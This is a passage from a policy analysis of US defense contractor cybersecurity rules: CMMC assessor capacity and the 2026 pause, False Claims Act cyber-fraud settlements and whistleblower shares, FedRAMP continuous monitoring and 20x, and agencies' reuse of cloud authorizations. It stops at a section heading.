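The number of companies is uncertain too. CyberSheath's *Why Defense Contractors Face a C3PAO Capacity Crisis* uses an estimate of 118,000, which would raise the number of assessments per team to about 186. CyberSheath benefits if contractors hurry to prepare, but even the Pentagon's lower estimate of 76,000 would mean 120 per team.

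The shortage was forecast for the program's later years, so the Pentagon did not need 1,600 assessors by November 2026. It projected only about 500 certifications in the first year, fewer than three per team, and expected full implementation to take seven years. The assessment industry still had to grow very quickly. For medium and large companies alone, the Federal Register forecasts 135 assessments in the first year and 4,452 in the fourth, a 33-fold increase.

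### GAO's warning about waivers

GAO found in a March 2026 report that the Pentagon's plans for CMMC covered six of the seven elements of a good strategy and only partly covered the seventh, outside factors that could stop the program from meeting its goals. One factor was the supply of assessors. Another was demand, because small companies might leave defense work rather than pay for certification. A third was a possible change in the security standard, because the Cyber AB and its training arm said they could need up to a year to update their courses and exams.

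Pentagon officials told GAO that they had not assessed these risks because the department could not control them, and that they planned to waive assessment requirements if problems arose. GAO objected that a waiver lets a purchase go ahead without adding assessors, and that frequent waivers could undermine the program's purpose of verifying compliance.

Waivers also would not have helped some of the companies that needed them. Under the Pentagon's guidance, waivers were inappropriate when the work had to go to contractors cleared to handle classified information. Those contractors' suppliers would still have needed certificates, even if no C3PAO had time to assess them.

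Joseph Kirschbaum, one of the GAO officials responsible for the report, repeated the criticism at an industry event in April, saying the Pentagon was relying too heavily on one tool (Washington Technology's *GAO warns DOD’s CMMC fix could become the program’s biggest threat*, 2026). The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation, and in a letter quoted by DefenseScoop, Davies promised to assess outside factors, including the capacity of the assessment industry. She suspended the requirement four months after the report came out.

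### Would the supply have caught up?

The Pentagon originally expected the market to supply enough assessors. When commenters on the proposed CMMC rule asked whether there would be enough, it replied that the program relied on supply and demand to expand capacity. The fees were a strong incentive to expand. At the Pentagon's estimate of about $31,000 per small-company assessment, 26,700 assessments would bring in more than $800 million a year.

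The number of assessors did grow once the rules were final.

| Date | C3PAOs | Certified assessors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 58 | About 300 | Guernsey |
| December 2025 | 92 | 633 | GAO |
| May 2026 | 103 | Not given | Host |

The first row comes from a consultancy's guide, Guernsey's *CMMC Final Rule Goes into Effect December 16, 2024*, and the last from Host (2026), *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*. The number of certified assessors roughly doubled in a year. If it had kept growing at that rate, it would have passed 1,600 in the spring of 2027, well before CMMC was due to reach all covered contracts in November 2028.

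Growth at that rate was far from certain. The most experienced people probably qualified first, and the number of C3PAOs was growing a little more slowly in 2026 than in 2025.

DIBCAC could also have become a bottleneck. C3PAOs had about seven certified assessors each in December 2025, so 1,600 assessors would have meant roughly 230 firms of that size. DIBCAC would have had to assess each firm every three years, or nearly 80 a year. Between 2019 and October 2024, it assessed 357 organizations of all kinds, an average of fewer than 70 a year. Unless existing C3PAOs had hired most of the new assessors, DIBCAC might have had to expand just to assess C3PAOs, even without its Level 3 work.

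Defenders of outside assessment can fairly reply that the Pentagon itself discouraged firms from entering the market. A prospective C3PAO must pay fees, train staff and secure its own network before it earns anything from assessments, so it needs to know that customers are coming. But the Pentagon kept changing its estimate of how many companies would need assessment. FedScoop reported in November 2021 that the estimate had fallen from 300,000 to as few as 40,000, and that the accreditation body's chief executive feared the assessor market could collapse. The Pentagon had hoped to let some companies with CUI assess themselves. MeriTalk's *DoD Expects More Companies to Need CMMC Level 2 Assessments* reports that the Pentagon later decided probably all of these companies, about 80,000, would need an outside assessment. The requirement did not start to appear in contracts until late 2025.

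This argument explains much of the shortage, although nobody knows how many assessors there would have been without the delays. The 2026 suspension will probably make investors more cautious because it came so close to a published deadline.

Demand for assessments has not disappeared, however. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, an assessment firm, in which 78 percent of respondents were still working toward certification or already had it. The figure is less useful because it combines the two groups, and a company with a certificate may not need another assessment for years. Among prime contractors, 23 percent were relaxing their certification requirements for suppliers and about 40 percent had not decided.

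### What scarcity does to waiting times and rigor

Contractors were already reporting long waits in spring 2026, when only a small fraction of them had certificates. Experts told Host that more C3PAOs would shorten the waits and lower the fees. Coalfire Federal's *The CMMC Capacity Crunch Has Quietly Started. Are You Ready?* (2026) warned that the backlog could delay certification for months or even years, but Coalfire Federal sells CMMC services, so the warning also promotes its business.

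Assessors may have too little time to check each objective well. At Level 2, an assessor has to consider 320 objectives. Two assessors working eight-hour days for two days would have six minutes of one person's time for each objective, including interviews and tests. In a five-day week they would have 15 minutes. Six minutes might be enough to read a login policy, but probably not to also interview an administrator and try to log in without a second factor.

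A shortage of assessors could make them more independent in one respect, because a C3PAO with a long waiting list can easily replace a lost customer and so has less reason to pass a company that should fail. When assessors are plentiful, some may compete by charging less and being lenient. The Pentagon would have to worry about rushed assessments during a shortage and lenient ones after it ended.

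The Pentagon could also have told C3PAOs which companies to assess first, but it declined to set priorities. A C3PAO could certify a company that made brackets for an old truck while a supplier of missile guidance parts waited, as long as the bracket maker had booked earlier or offered more money. With too few assessors for everyone, the program's most thorough Level 2 checks would have gone to the companies that bought them first.

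## How the False Claims Act punishes false compliance statements

A contractor that inflates its score during the pause runs two main risks: a visit from DIBCAC and a lawsuit under the False Claims Act. Congress passed the Act during the Civil War to deal with suppliers who cheated the Union army. It lets the government recover several times what a false claim cost it. In October 2021 the Justice Department began its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative, which uses the Act against companies that misstate their cybersecurity. SecurityInfoWatch's *DOJ Doubles Down on Contractor Cyber Compliance Scrutiny* points out that a company can be liable even if nobody has broken into its network.

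### What the government has to prove

Suppose a machine shop gives itself a score of 110, wins a contract for missile fins and sends the Pentagon ten invoices of $100,000 each. But it has never set up multifactor login. To win a case, the government must show that the shop made a false claim for payment, that it knew the claim was false, and that the falsehood was important enough to affect the government's decision to pay.

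Each invoice to the government is a claim. A company that never bills the government can still be liable if it causes someone else to submit a false claim. Swiss Automation, an Illinois machining company, supplied parts to prime contractors. In December 2025 it agreed to pay $421,234 over allegations that it had not adequately protected drawings of those parts, according to the Justice Department's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234*.

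Even if the shop's invoices don't mention cybersecurity, its score is a statement to the government. If the score helped the shop win the contract, the government can argue that every later invoice is false too. The Supreme Court accepted another basis for liability in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), a case about a clinic that billed Medicaid for treatment by unqualified staff. It held that a bill can be a misleading half-truth if it describes what the company provided but omits that the company broke an important rule.

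CMMC also requires a new affirmation of compliance every year. If the shop had multifactor login when it scored itself in 2026 but then switched it off, its 2027 affirmation is false even though its score was true.

"Knowing" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth as well as lying, and the government does not have to prove intent to defraud. An owner who entered a score of 110 without reading the requirements could be liable, but one who read them carefully and honestly misunderstood a requirement probably would not be, because the Supreme Court held in 2023 that knowledge depends on what the defendant actually believed. The Act therefore does little about mistakes like confusing "mobile code" with mobile phones, although they can leave drawings just as exposed as a lie would.

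A contractor's best defense is to argue that the falsehood did not matter, or in legal terms, that it was not material. In *Escobar*, the Supreme Court described the test for materiality as demanding. If the government pays a claim even though it knows the company has broken a rule, that is strong evidence that the rule was not material. Pentagon officials have said publicly that most contractors they assess fall short, so a defendant could argue that the Pentagon knew this and kept paying.

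A false compliance statement can still be material when the government knows that many contractors fall short, because it may not know that a particular contractor does. Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines, argued that it had told the government about its shortcomings. In 2019 a federal judge let the case continue because the whistleblower alleged that the company had disclosed only some of them. CMMC should make materiality easier to prove, since a contractor must have the required status to win the contract.

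### What a false statement can cost

A company that loses in court pays triple damages plus a penalty for each false claim, which at 2025 rates was between about $14,000 and $29,000:

payment = (3 × the government's loss) + (penalty × number of false claims)

The loss is hard to measure because the Pentagon did receive its missile fins. If a court valued the missing security at $50,000, the machine shop would owe $150,000 in damages and $140,000 to $290,000 in penalties for its ten invoices. If the court decided that the Pentagon would never have bought the fins if it had known the truth, the damages alone could reach $3 million. This uncertainty gives both sides a reason to settle.

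Settlements usually cost less than the maximum. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) with Honeywell Aerospace set the payment at $2,042,518.80, of which $972,628 was restitution. The total is 2.1 times the restitution, while a court could order three times. Honeywell also had to pay $350,000 toward the whistleblower's legal costs, and it may not pass these expenses on to the government through other contracts.

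### Two scores for the same company

MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor for the Army and Air Force, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. The company was therefore missing safeguards worth 252 of the 313 points it could lose. MORSECORP did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

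Before the consultant reported, MORSECORP might have argued that it had misjudged its own security. That defense was much harder to sustain over the next 11 months. The company also admitted that it had used an outside email host for years without ensuring that the host met security requirements equivalent to FedRAMP's Moderate baseline.

The gap at LOGZONE, the Alabama contractor that had given itself 110, was even wider. DIBCAC scored it in 2024, and the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* gives the result as −170. The two cases allow a direct comparison between a company's own score and the government's, which the inspector general's audits do not. But they are a poor guide to the average contractor, because the government is more likely to pursue a company when the difference is very large.

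A score can also be false because it describes the wrong system. The government alleged that Georgia Tech had reported a score of 98 for a campus-wide computer system that did not exist. Its research affiliate paid $875,000 in 2025 to settle the case, which concerned work for the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, according to the Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*.

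### Larger contractors and new owners

Aerojet paid $9 million in 2022, according to the Justice Department's *Aerojet Rocketdyne Agrees to Pay $9 Million*. Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million in 2024 over its contracts with the Pentagon and NASA.

In 2025, Raytheon, its parent RTX and a company called Nightwing agreed to pay $8.4 million. According to Alston & Bird, a law firm, the case covered 29 contracts and subcontracts between 2015 and 2021. Nightwing had no part in the alleged conduct. The Justice Department's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group* says that RTX sold the business concerned in March 2024, and Mayer Brown (2026) says that the buyer also took on the liability.

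In November 2026, ILC Dover and its affiliate ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million over contracts with the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. Starks (2026), in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*, reports allegations that the companies stored sensitive data in the cloud without proper safeguards and did not keep the required security plans. Their parent company, Ingersoll Rand, said it learned of the matter after buying ILC Dover in June 2024 and had brought the business into compliance by October. Smoak (2026), in *ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M*, calls the sum a record, while Starks calls it one of the bigger settlements.

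Later that month, Policy Authority's *Cyber Settlements Put Audit Trails Under Scrutiny* reported that Johnson Controls and two subsidiaries had agreed to pay $5 million over contracts with four agencies, including the Pentagon.

New owners have good reason to look for problems like these and report them. Aero Turbine, a California contractor, and its private equity owner paid $1.75 million in 2025. The government gave them credit for disclosing the violations themselves, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Settles Cybersecurity FCA Claims with PE Firm and Government Contractors*.

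### Why insiders report their employers

The Act lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf. A successful whistleblower receives between 15 and 30 percent of the money recovered, according to Whistleblower Law Collaborative, which represented the whistleblower in the MORSECORP case. The share is usually higher when the government does not join the case. Brian Markus, a former Aerojet employee, pursued his case without the government and received $2.61 million, or 29 percent.

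When the government joined in, whistleblowers received about 18 percent:

| Case | Whistleblower's job | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP | Head of security | $851,000 |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | Director of engineering | $1,512,000 |
| Honeywell Aerospace | Employee | $375,823 |
| ILC | Director of cybersecurity | $2,350,000 |

These people often know what an assessor would need days to find out. The reward also works against the conflict of interest that the Cyber AB described among technical staff. A security chief whose warnings are ignored can take them to the Justice Department, and the Act forbids the company to retaliate.

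But a machine shop with 12 employees may not have a security chief. If the owner sets up the network, calculates the score and signs the affirmation, nobody else may know that the score is wrong. Whistleblowers therefore probably do more to keep large companies honest than small ones. LOGZONE's case began with a government audit rather than a whistleblower, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ’s LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations*. DIBCAC's checks could be especially valuable at companies too small to have a likely whistleblower, but it concentrates on priority programs.

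### Years between the statement and the settlement

Whistleblowers file under seal, so that the government can investigate before the company finds out. This can take years.

| Case | Alleged violations | Lawsuit or audit | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raytheon and Nightwing | 2015–2021 | August 2021 | May 2025 |
| MORSECORP | 2018–2023 | January 2023 | March 2025 |
| Honeywell Aerospace | 2020–2023 | March 2022 | August 2026 |
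| LOGZONE | 2021–2025 | 2024 | June 2026 |

The filing dates for the first two cases come from Foley & Lardner's *Another FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Reinforces the Enforcement Trend* (2025) and *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*.

In these cases, the settlement came five to ten years after the first alleged violation, and the information could remain exposed for much of that time. At Honeywell, the alleged violations continued for 21 months after the whistleblower sued. If she was right, the secrecy that helped the investigation may also have delayed fixing the network.

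### Whether the threat is strong enough

The 11 settlements described here span more than four years. The Pentagon expected roughly 80,000 companies to need outside certification, so this is about one settlement for every 7,300 companies. There are probably other settlements, and sealed lawsuits do not appear in any count. But even three times as many settlements would be only one for every 2,400 companies.

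A contractor interested only in money would compare what it saves by ignoring the rules with what it would pay if caught. If it saved the whole $388,600 in SBA's estimate for self-assessed compliance and risked a settlement the size of LOGZONE's, cheating would pay unless the chance of getting caught was above:

388,600 ÷ 507,144 ≈ 77 percent

This exaggerates the temptation. SBA's estimate may be high, many companies already have some of the safeguards, and a company that gets caught has to pay lawyers and then install the missing ones anyway. The government can also bar it from future contracts, a right that the Honeywell agreement expressly preserved. If this raised the cost of getting caught to $2 million, the break-even chance would fall to about 19 percent, still far above the chance implied by the number of settlements.

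Fortunately, not all contractors think this way. An executive who has to sign an affirmation may worry about even an unlikely lawsuit, particularly after the company's lawyers have warned about MORSECORP. Many contractors also report low scores, as the CyberSheath survey showed, but under the 2020 rule a low score did not disqualify them. CMMC sets a minimum, so contractors now have a stronger incentive to inflate their scores, and the Act is harder to rely on as a deterrent.

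Other contractors also learn less from settlements than they would from court judgments. Most of these companies admitted nothing, though MORSECORP accepted the facts. The Honeywell agreement names two networks but does not list the safeguards they lacked, so other contractors cannot tell from it which mistake to avoid. It identifies the contract only by referring to a letter sent to the company's lawyers.

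Individuals may face more serious consequences than their employers. The Honeywell agreement did not rule out criminal charges or claims against individuals. Parker Poe's *DOJ Cybersecurity Settlement Highlights Continued FCA Enforcement Risk for Government Contractors* (2026) refers to criminal enforcement over alleged cybersecurity misrepresentations. The threat of prosecution would remain useful if outside certification returned, because a C3PAO also depends on the company to show it the right systems and answer its questions truthfully.

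### Legal risk during the pause

Ramish and Prince argue the pause may increase contractors' legal risk, because companies must still affirm their Level 2 status but no longer need a C3PAO to confirm it. An outside assessor might have found the missing multifactor login before the owner signed. A certificate would also have helped the owner argue later that the mistake was honest. Jenner & Block is more cautious, saying the pause may "arguably heighten" the risk.

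Law firms benefit when contractors take this danger seriously, but the reasoning is sound. The Justice Department has also kept bringing cases. *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026), its September announcement of the Honeywell settlement, quotes an official who promised further investigations. However, the settlements announced since July all concern conduct from before the pause. If future cases take as long as those in the table, a false affirmation made in late 2026 would lead to a settlement between about 2031 and 2036.

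According to Hive Systems, the Pentagon ordered the pause partly because it believed the threat of False Claims Act cases was enough to make contractors comply. Hive Systems disagrees, arguing that contractors have faced this threat since 2017, yet only about 1,800 of the 80,000 that would eventually need certificates have obtained them. That is weak evidence that the threat is not enough, because certificates were not available for most of that period and a company can comply without one. The inspector general's audits are stronger evidence, because they found basic safeguards missing at companies already legally required to have them.

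The Act also repays the government in money, which cannot make stolen information secret again. If a foreign government copies the drawings of a missile's guidance system, the Pentagon may have to assume that its adversary studied the design during the several years it took to reach a settlement. An assessment before the contract begins at least gives the company a chance to fix weaknesses in its security before it receives the drawings.

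## What is checked after approval

Suppose a machine shop passes a CMMC assessment in March, and the owner switches off two-factor login in June. The assessment was accurate in March but no longer describes the shop's network. CMMC largely relies on the company to stay compliant between assessments, while FedRAMP requires cloud providers to keep producing evidence.

### Three years between assessments

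Level 2 assessments are three years apart, and the yearly affirmations in between do not require scans or other new evidence. The Pentagon's program rule calls for a new assessment after a major change to the network, such as one that follows a merger, while the yearly affirmation covers smaller changes. Nine months could therefore pass before anyone at the machine shop has to make a statement covering the missing login protection, and almost three years before an assessor looks at it.

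This is part of what Davies meant when she said that compliance does not equal security. At a conference in September 2026, she called compliance "a point-in-time check of where are you right now" and argued that security has to be continuous. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon wants to move away from point-in-time assessments.

Her complaint is fair, but it applies equally to the Level 2 self-assessments that the pause left in place, which are no more frequent.

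### One month at a cloud provider

FedRAMP has long required continuous monitoring. Under its older process, described in FedRAMP's *Continuous Monitoring Overview*, a provider uploads an updated remediation plan, an updated inventory and vulnerability scan reports every month. Officials at the agencies that use the service review these files and decide whether the risk is still acceptable. An outside assessor tests the service once a year. The assessor also checks whether the provider fixed flaws on time, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *What You Need to Know About FedRAMP Continuous Monitoring*.

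In June 2026, FedRAMP (2026) called monthly scanning "insufficient". The government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, had just ordered agencies to decide which flaws to fix first based partly on whether attackers can reach them and whether attackers are already exploiting them. In response, FedRAMP brought its new vulnerability rules forward by almost six months, to December 7, 2026. It plans to revoke the certification of any provider not following the rules by March 7, 2027.

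A company that runs an online appointment system for several agencies might hold a Class C certification under FedRAMP's newer 20x process. If so, *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (FedRAMP, 2026) requires it to confirm at least every three days that its machines are working as documented. The company should also scan a sample of similar machines every three days, and every two weeks check any equipment whose settings tend to drift.

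On March 2, a scan finds a flaw in the software that receives appointment requests. Under FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026), the company should evaluate the flaw within five days. It has to judge whether attackers could probably exploit the flaw, whether they could reach it from the internet, and how much they could harm agencies, on a scale from N1 to N5. The company decides that attackers could do both and could disrupt more than one agency, so it rates the flaw N4. If it finishes the evaluation on March 7, it has until March 11 to reduce the danger.

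The table shows the deadlines for flaws that attackers can probably exploit and can reach from the internet.

| Possible effect | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5: debilitating for more than one agency | 4 days | 2 days | 12 hours |
| N4: debilitating for one agency, or disruptive for several | 8 days | 4 days | 2 days |
| N3: disruptive for one agency | 32 days | 16 days | 8 days |
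| N2: narrow effects | 96 days | 48 days | 24 days |

The company does not have to remove the flaw by March 11. It could filter out the harmful requests first, so that attackers can no longer reach the flaw from the internet, and repair the software later. Even so, the new schedule is much faster. If a flaw appears just after one scan and the next scan catches it, the longest delay before the company reduces the danger is:

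3 days to the next scan + 5 to evaluate + 4 to act = 12 days

With monthly scans and the older 30-day limit for high-risk flaws, it could take about 60 days.

At the end of the month, the company must tell the agencies that use the service what flaws it has found and what it has done about them. If it will not fully deal with a flaw within 192 days, it must list the flaw as "accepted" and explain why. These lists replace remediation plans, which FedRAMP abolished because, it said, providers mostly used them to live with weaknesses for a long time. CMMC is stricter, because a contractor with conditional status loses that status if a gap is still open after 180 days. A cloud provider can leave a flaw unfixed and keep its certification, but its customers know about the flaw and can take their data elsewhere.

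The new rules still rely heavily on the provider's judgment. If the company had decided that attackers probably could not exploit its N4 flaw, the deadline would have been 64 days instead of four. FedRAMP says most flaws that scanners find are unlikely to be exploitable, so many such decisions will be correct. It warns that reckless or deliberate misjudgments will count against a provider's certification, but they may be discovered only after an attack. The checks every three days and the monthly report are mandatory, but the repair deadlines are only recommendations.

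An outside assessor checks this judgment every year. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) tells assessors to examine the safeguards themselves, including the underlying code where appropriate, and not just documents or screenshots. For a firewall, the assessor must confirm that rules for blocking traffic exist and that the firewall blocks it. Under the older process, Rev5, assessors must test a core list of controls every year but can spread the rest over three years. Rev5 can therefore take as long as CMMC to cover every control, but an outside assessor returns each year and retests whatever failed last time.

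### Changing a system after approval

Scans look for flaws that appear in a system, but providers also change their systems on purpose. Under the older process described in FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, a provider needed an agency's approval before making any change likely to affect security, apart from routine maintenance.

Requiring companies to get permission before changing a service gave agencies control, but it slowed improvements. According to FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026), this requirement was one of the largest incentives for companies to build separate government versions of their services. A company could improve its commercial version at any time, while federal employees waited for the same features.

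FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) tells providers to sort each change into a category. FedRAMP drafted the notification process in April 2025, published it for 20x that June, and opened it to providers certified under Rev5 in February 2026. It will start requiring Rev5 providers to use the process in January 2027.

| Change | Example | Notice to agencies | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
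| Routine recurring | Installing an ordinary software patch | None | Not needed |
| Adaptive | Replacing a scanning tool with a similar one | Within 10 business days after finishing | Not needed |
| Transformative | Moving the service to a different infrastructure supplier | 30 and 10 business days before starting, then within 5 after finishing and 5 after testing | Recommended beforehand if a security decision needs human judgment |
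| Change of certification class | Moving from Class B to Class C | Outside the notification process | New assessment required |

A change of class is the only kind of change that always requires an outside assessor. The yearly assessment still follows every change. In an emergency, a provider may make even a transformative change first and explain it afterwards.

Suppose the appointment company wants to replace the component that encrypts its stored records because the manufacturer is ending support for it. The new component meets the same federal standard.

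Under the older process, the company would have discussed the security impact with the agency, submitted a written request, and hired an assessor to write a test plan. The agency would have had to approve the request and the plan before the swap. The assessor would then have tested the new component, and the agency would have decided whether to accept the result or make the company fix the problem or reverse the change. For a small change like this, the agency might have accepted a letter from the assessor instead of the full plan and report.

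The new rules list this kind of swap as an adaptive change. The company's engineers install the component, then confirm that the encryption works and is set up securely. If they finish on Monday, March 1, 2027, the company has until March 15 to tell its customers why it made the change, how the change affects them and whether it creates new risks. No assessor has to look at the component until the next yearly assessment.

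If the new component did not meet the same standard, the swap would no longer fit that example, and the company might have to treat it as transformative and give six weeks' notice. However, FedRAMP has relaxed its encryption rule and now expects federally validated encryption only for sensitive data. Providers document where they use validated encryption so each agency can decide whether that is enough. FedRAMP proposed further changes to its rules on encryption components in October 2026.

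Notification is better than approval for like-for-like replacements, because a slow approval can leave a service running on an unsupported component. However, a provider may call a transformative change "adaptive" to avoid the wait. FedRAMP can ask for the provider's record of how it classified a change, and can require a provider under a formal corrective action plan to resume asking for permission.

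### FedRAMP 20x and its indicators

Rev5 certification involves monthly scans and yearly visits, but FedRAMP has still described it as a "point-in-time assessment based primarily on a review of filed paperwork". Davies makes a similar complaint about CMMC. A Rev5 provider's security plan alone often runs to more than 800 pages, and it can be out of date soon after the assessor reads it.

FedRAMP announced 20x in March 2025 to replace much of this writing with data. The process is built around key security indicators, short statements of results that a provider has to demonstrate. Two of the indicators in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) are that the provider logs and monitors changes to its service and that each user or device can reach only what it needs. The provider writes programs that keep testing whether such statements are true and publishes the results in a format that agencies'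 software can read.

In Fed Gov Today's *FedRAMP 20x Is Recasting Compliance as Continuous Trust*, an article sponsored by the technology reseller Carahsoft, FedRAMP's chief of staff, Ryan Hoesing, used multifactor login to explain the difference between checking a setting once and measuring its use every day. An assessor might once have accepted a screenshot showing that the setting was on. Hoesing would rather know what percentage of each day's logins used it. If 300 of a service's 10,000 logins in a day skip the second factor, the screenshot still shows the setting on, but the daily figure is 97 percent, and someone can ask why the other 300 skipped it.

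Bright Defense's *FedRAMP 20x Reshapes Federal Cloud Certification*, a compliance vendor's guide, says Class C applicants must supply at least six months of measurements, so a provider also cannot produce a record of good results the week before an audit.

FedRAMP tried the idea in two pilots. The first ran from April to September 2025 at the Low level and drew 26 complete applications, according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*. FedRAMP concluded that providers could demonstrate their security in almost real time. But it reviewed only 13 of the applications during the pilot, and their quality ranged from excellent to "terribly confusing". FedRAMP was also short-staffed. Nextgov's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025) reported that it was down to 28 employees and that its budget had fallen from $22 million to $11 million that year.

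The second pilot, from November 2025 to March 2026, tested the indicators at the Moderate level. FedRAMP received 14 qualifying applications, approved its first group in March and had approved six more services by late April (FedRAMP, 2026). Assessors liked working closely with providers but were unsure how deeply to test and how much to cover. This is a serious gap in a program meant to produce comparable evidence, because two assessors could examine the same service very differently.

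The pilots show that providers can build such a system, but they were not designed to test whether it prevents break-ins. The participants were also not typical. The second pilot admitted only companies that had passed the first, AI services that had been given priority, and a few critical tools such as compliance software.

As of early November 2026, Will counted seven full 20x certifications at Class A, one at Class C, and none at B or D. Another 12 services held pilot certifications at Class B and about 14 at Class C. Nearly 100 more had started the process. FedRAMP says agencies use the pilot services widely, but acknowledges that it lacks the data to show this properly. It published draft requirements for the Class D pilot in October. It will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on June 11, 2027, and existing ones will remain active until at least the end of 2028.

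### What automation misses and who reads the results

FedRAMP's list of indicators is short, but FedRAMP warns in its guidance that more than 150 other rules also apply. Rev5 providers must also convert their Word and Excel files into structured data, which requires buying or building new software. This is probably worthwhile for a large cloud company, since its engineers can reuse the checks every day. A small vendor may just end up paying engineers instead of paying consultants to write documents.

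Evidence helps agencies only if someone looks at it. Under the old system, employees had to work through spreadsheets and long documents by hand. FedRAMP's approach is to have software filter the data and direct people to the most serious risks. For vulnerability reports, it recommends that agencies generally review only overdue and accepted flaws rated above N2.

That is sensible advice, but agencies only *should* review the reports that providers *must* send. An agency with a busy security team and no suitable software could ignore every report without breaking this rule. The provider would still have a reason to find its own flaws, but the agency would be much like a Pentagon office that files a contractor's affirmation and never looks at it again.

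Automation also works better for some safeguards than for others. A program can count logins without a second factor, but it can't easily measure whether executives support the company's security goals, another of the indicators. It may be able to record that every employee finished a training course without showing that any of them would recognize a phishing message. This creates a risk that providers will focus on whatever looks good on a chart.

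FedRAMP automates only some checks. Providers must check the non-machine parts of their service, such as procedures, at least every three months, and assessors should question the provider's experts and test what they say. Automated checks can also be wrong, for instance if a program counts logins on the main system but misses those on an old one. In the second pilot, FedRAMP found that reviews went faster when assessors had read the code behind the checks. It also tells providers to treat a failure in their flaw-detection process as a flaw. These measures help, but they depend on assessors who can read code and know how much of it to read.

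### Continuous checks for defense contractors

Davies wants continuous security from defense contractors too, but FedRAMP's methods would be hard for them to copy. A cloud provider's engineers can query the machines that run its service at any time, while a machine shop has to protect paper drawings and escort visitors, and may have nobody who can write an automated check. The number of reports would also be a problem. If each of the roughly 80,000 companies expected to need outside certification reported monthly, the Pentagon would receive about 960,000 reports a year.

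A smaller version might work. The Pentagon could ask contractors for a few automatic measurements, such as the share of logins that used a second factor and the number of serious flaws still open after 30 days. These would cover the most common weaknesses in the 2019 audit, and the first would have revealed the machine shop's missing login protection in June instead of the following March. Contractors would still supply the numbers, so DIBCAC would have to check a sample. But an owner hiding the same problem would have to falsify data month after month, which is harder to explain as an honest mistake than one optimistic score.

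## How one approval is reused by other agencies and by defense contractors

Agencies can reuse a cloud service's existing FedRAMP assessment, so the provider doesn't need a new one for each agency. For example, if a parks agency approves an online appointment system for booking tours, an agency that runs medical clinics and later wants the same system can read the existing assessment instead of ordering its own. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, calls this "do once, use many times", according to GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024).

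The second agency still has to decide whether to accept the risk. A leak of tour bookings would be embarrassing, but a leak of clinic appointments could reveal who is receiving psychiatric care. The assessment covers the service's security, but not how much a failure would hurt the clinics' patients or whether clinic staff will set up the service properly.

### The presumption that an assessment is adequate

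FedRAMP began in 2011 under a memorandum from OMB, the White House budget office. Congress put it into law in December 2022 with the FedRAMP Authorization Act, which uses the older word "authorization" for what FedRAMP now calls certification. Under the U.S. Code section *Roles and responsibilities of agencies*, an agency must look for an existing authorization before starting its own, and use the existing assessment as far as practicable. The agency must also presume that the assessment is adequate.

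An agency can overcome this presumption by showing a "demonstrable need" for more security than the authorization covers, or by finding the existing materials "wholly or substantially deficient", in which case it must record its reasons. The clinics could therefore ask for extra protection for psychiatric appointments, but could not reject the assessment just because they prefer their own assessor.

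OMB's memorandum M-24-15, *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (Young, 2024), explains how to apply the law. Under the memorandum, the presumption applies only to uses at or below the authorization's impact level, and only while the provider keeps up with continuous monitoring. FedRAMP's director decides what risk is acceptable for a service that carries the FedRAMP label, and each agency's officials decide what risk is acceptable for their agency.

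The presumption will lapse on December 23, 2027, unless Congress renews that part of the law. Agencies reused each other's work before 2022, so they would probably continue, but an agency that wanted a fresh assessment could more easily insist on one.

### How much agencies reuse, and what it saves

GAO found that the 24 major agencies' use of FedRAMP authorizations rose from 390 in June 2017 to 1,478 in April 2023. By then, FedRAMP had 300 authorized services, so each had about five uses on average.

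Coalfire, a company that assesses cloud services, gives a much higher count in *RAMPcon Insights*, with a total of 11,738 uses on FedRAMP's public Marketplace. Much of the difference is probably due to how a use is defined. According to Knox Systems' *The FedRAMP Marketplace Explained*, the Marketplace also counted approvals of other products built on a service. If the appointment system ran on Amazon's servers, an agency's approval of it would also add to Amazon's total.

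A few services account for much of the reuse. In May 2026, FedRAMP listed 1,158 reuses for Amazon's GovCloud, 656 for one of Okta's login services and 606 for Google Workspace. Many smaller products had none, although some were still waiting for approval. FedRAMP stopped publishing the figures in July.

The savings are harder to measure. Eight providers told GAO that they had spent about $12.4 million to get authorized, or $1.55 million each on average. Divided among five agency customers, that average comes to $310,000 per agency. But repeating the process for each agency would not have cost five times as much, because some providers' figures included system upgrades that they would have made only once. Another provider counted only its assessor's fee, about $367,000.

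Most agencies that sponsored a service, meaning they approved it first, estimated their own costs at $69,000 to $400,000. GAO did not report what later agencies spend reviewing the same files, so its figures cannot show how much reuse saves the government.

Sponsorship also creates a free-rider problem, since the first agency does work that benefits all the others. FedRAMP (2025) quoted an industry group's complaint that several agencies sponsored none of the cloud services they used and relied on other agencies for both approval and monitoring. Nearly 90 services were waiting for authorization at the time. M-24-15 eases the bottleneck by letting FedRAMP approve a service without a sponsor, but the service may then get its label before any agency has studied it for a particular use.

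### When a defense contractor uses the cloud

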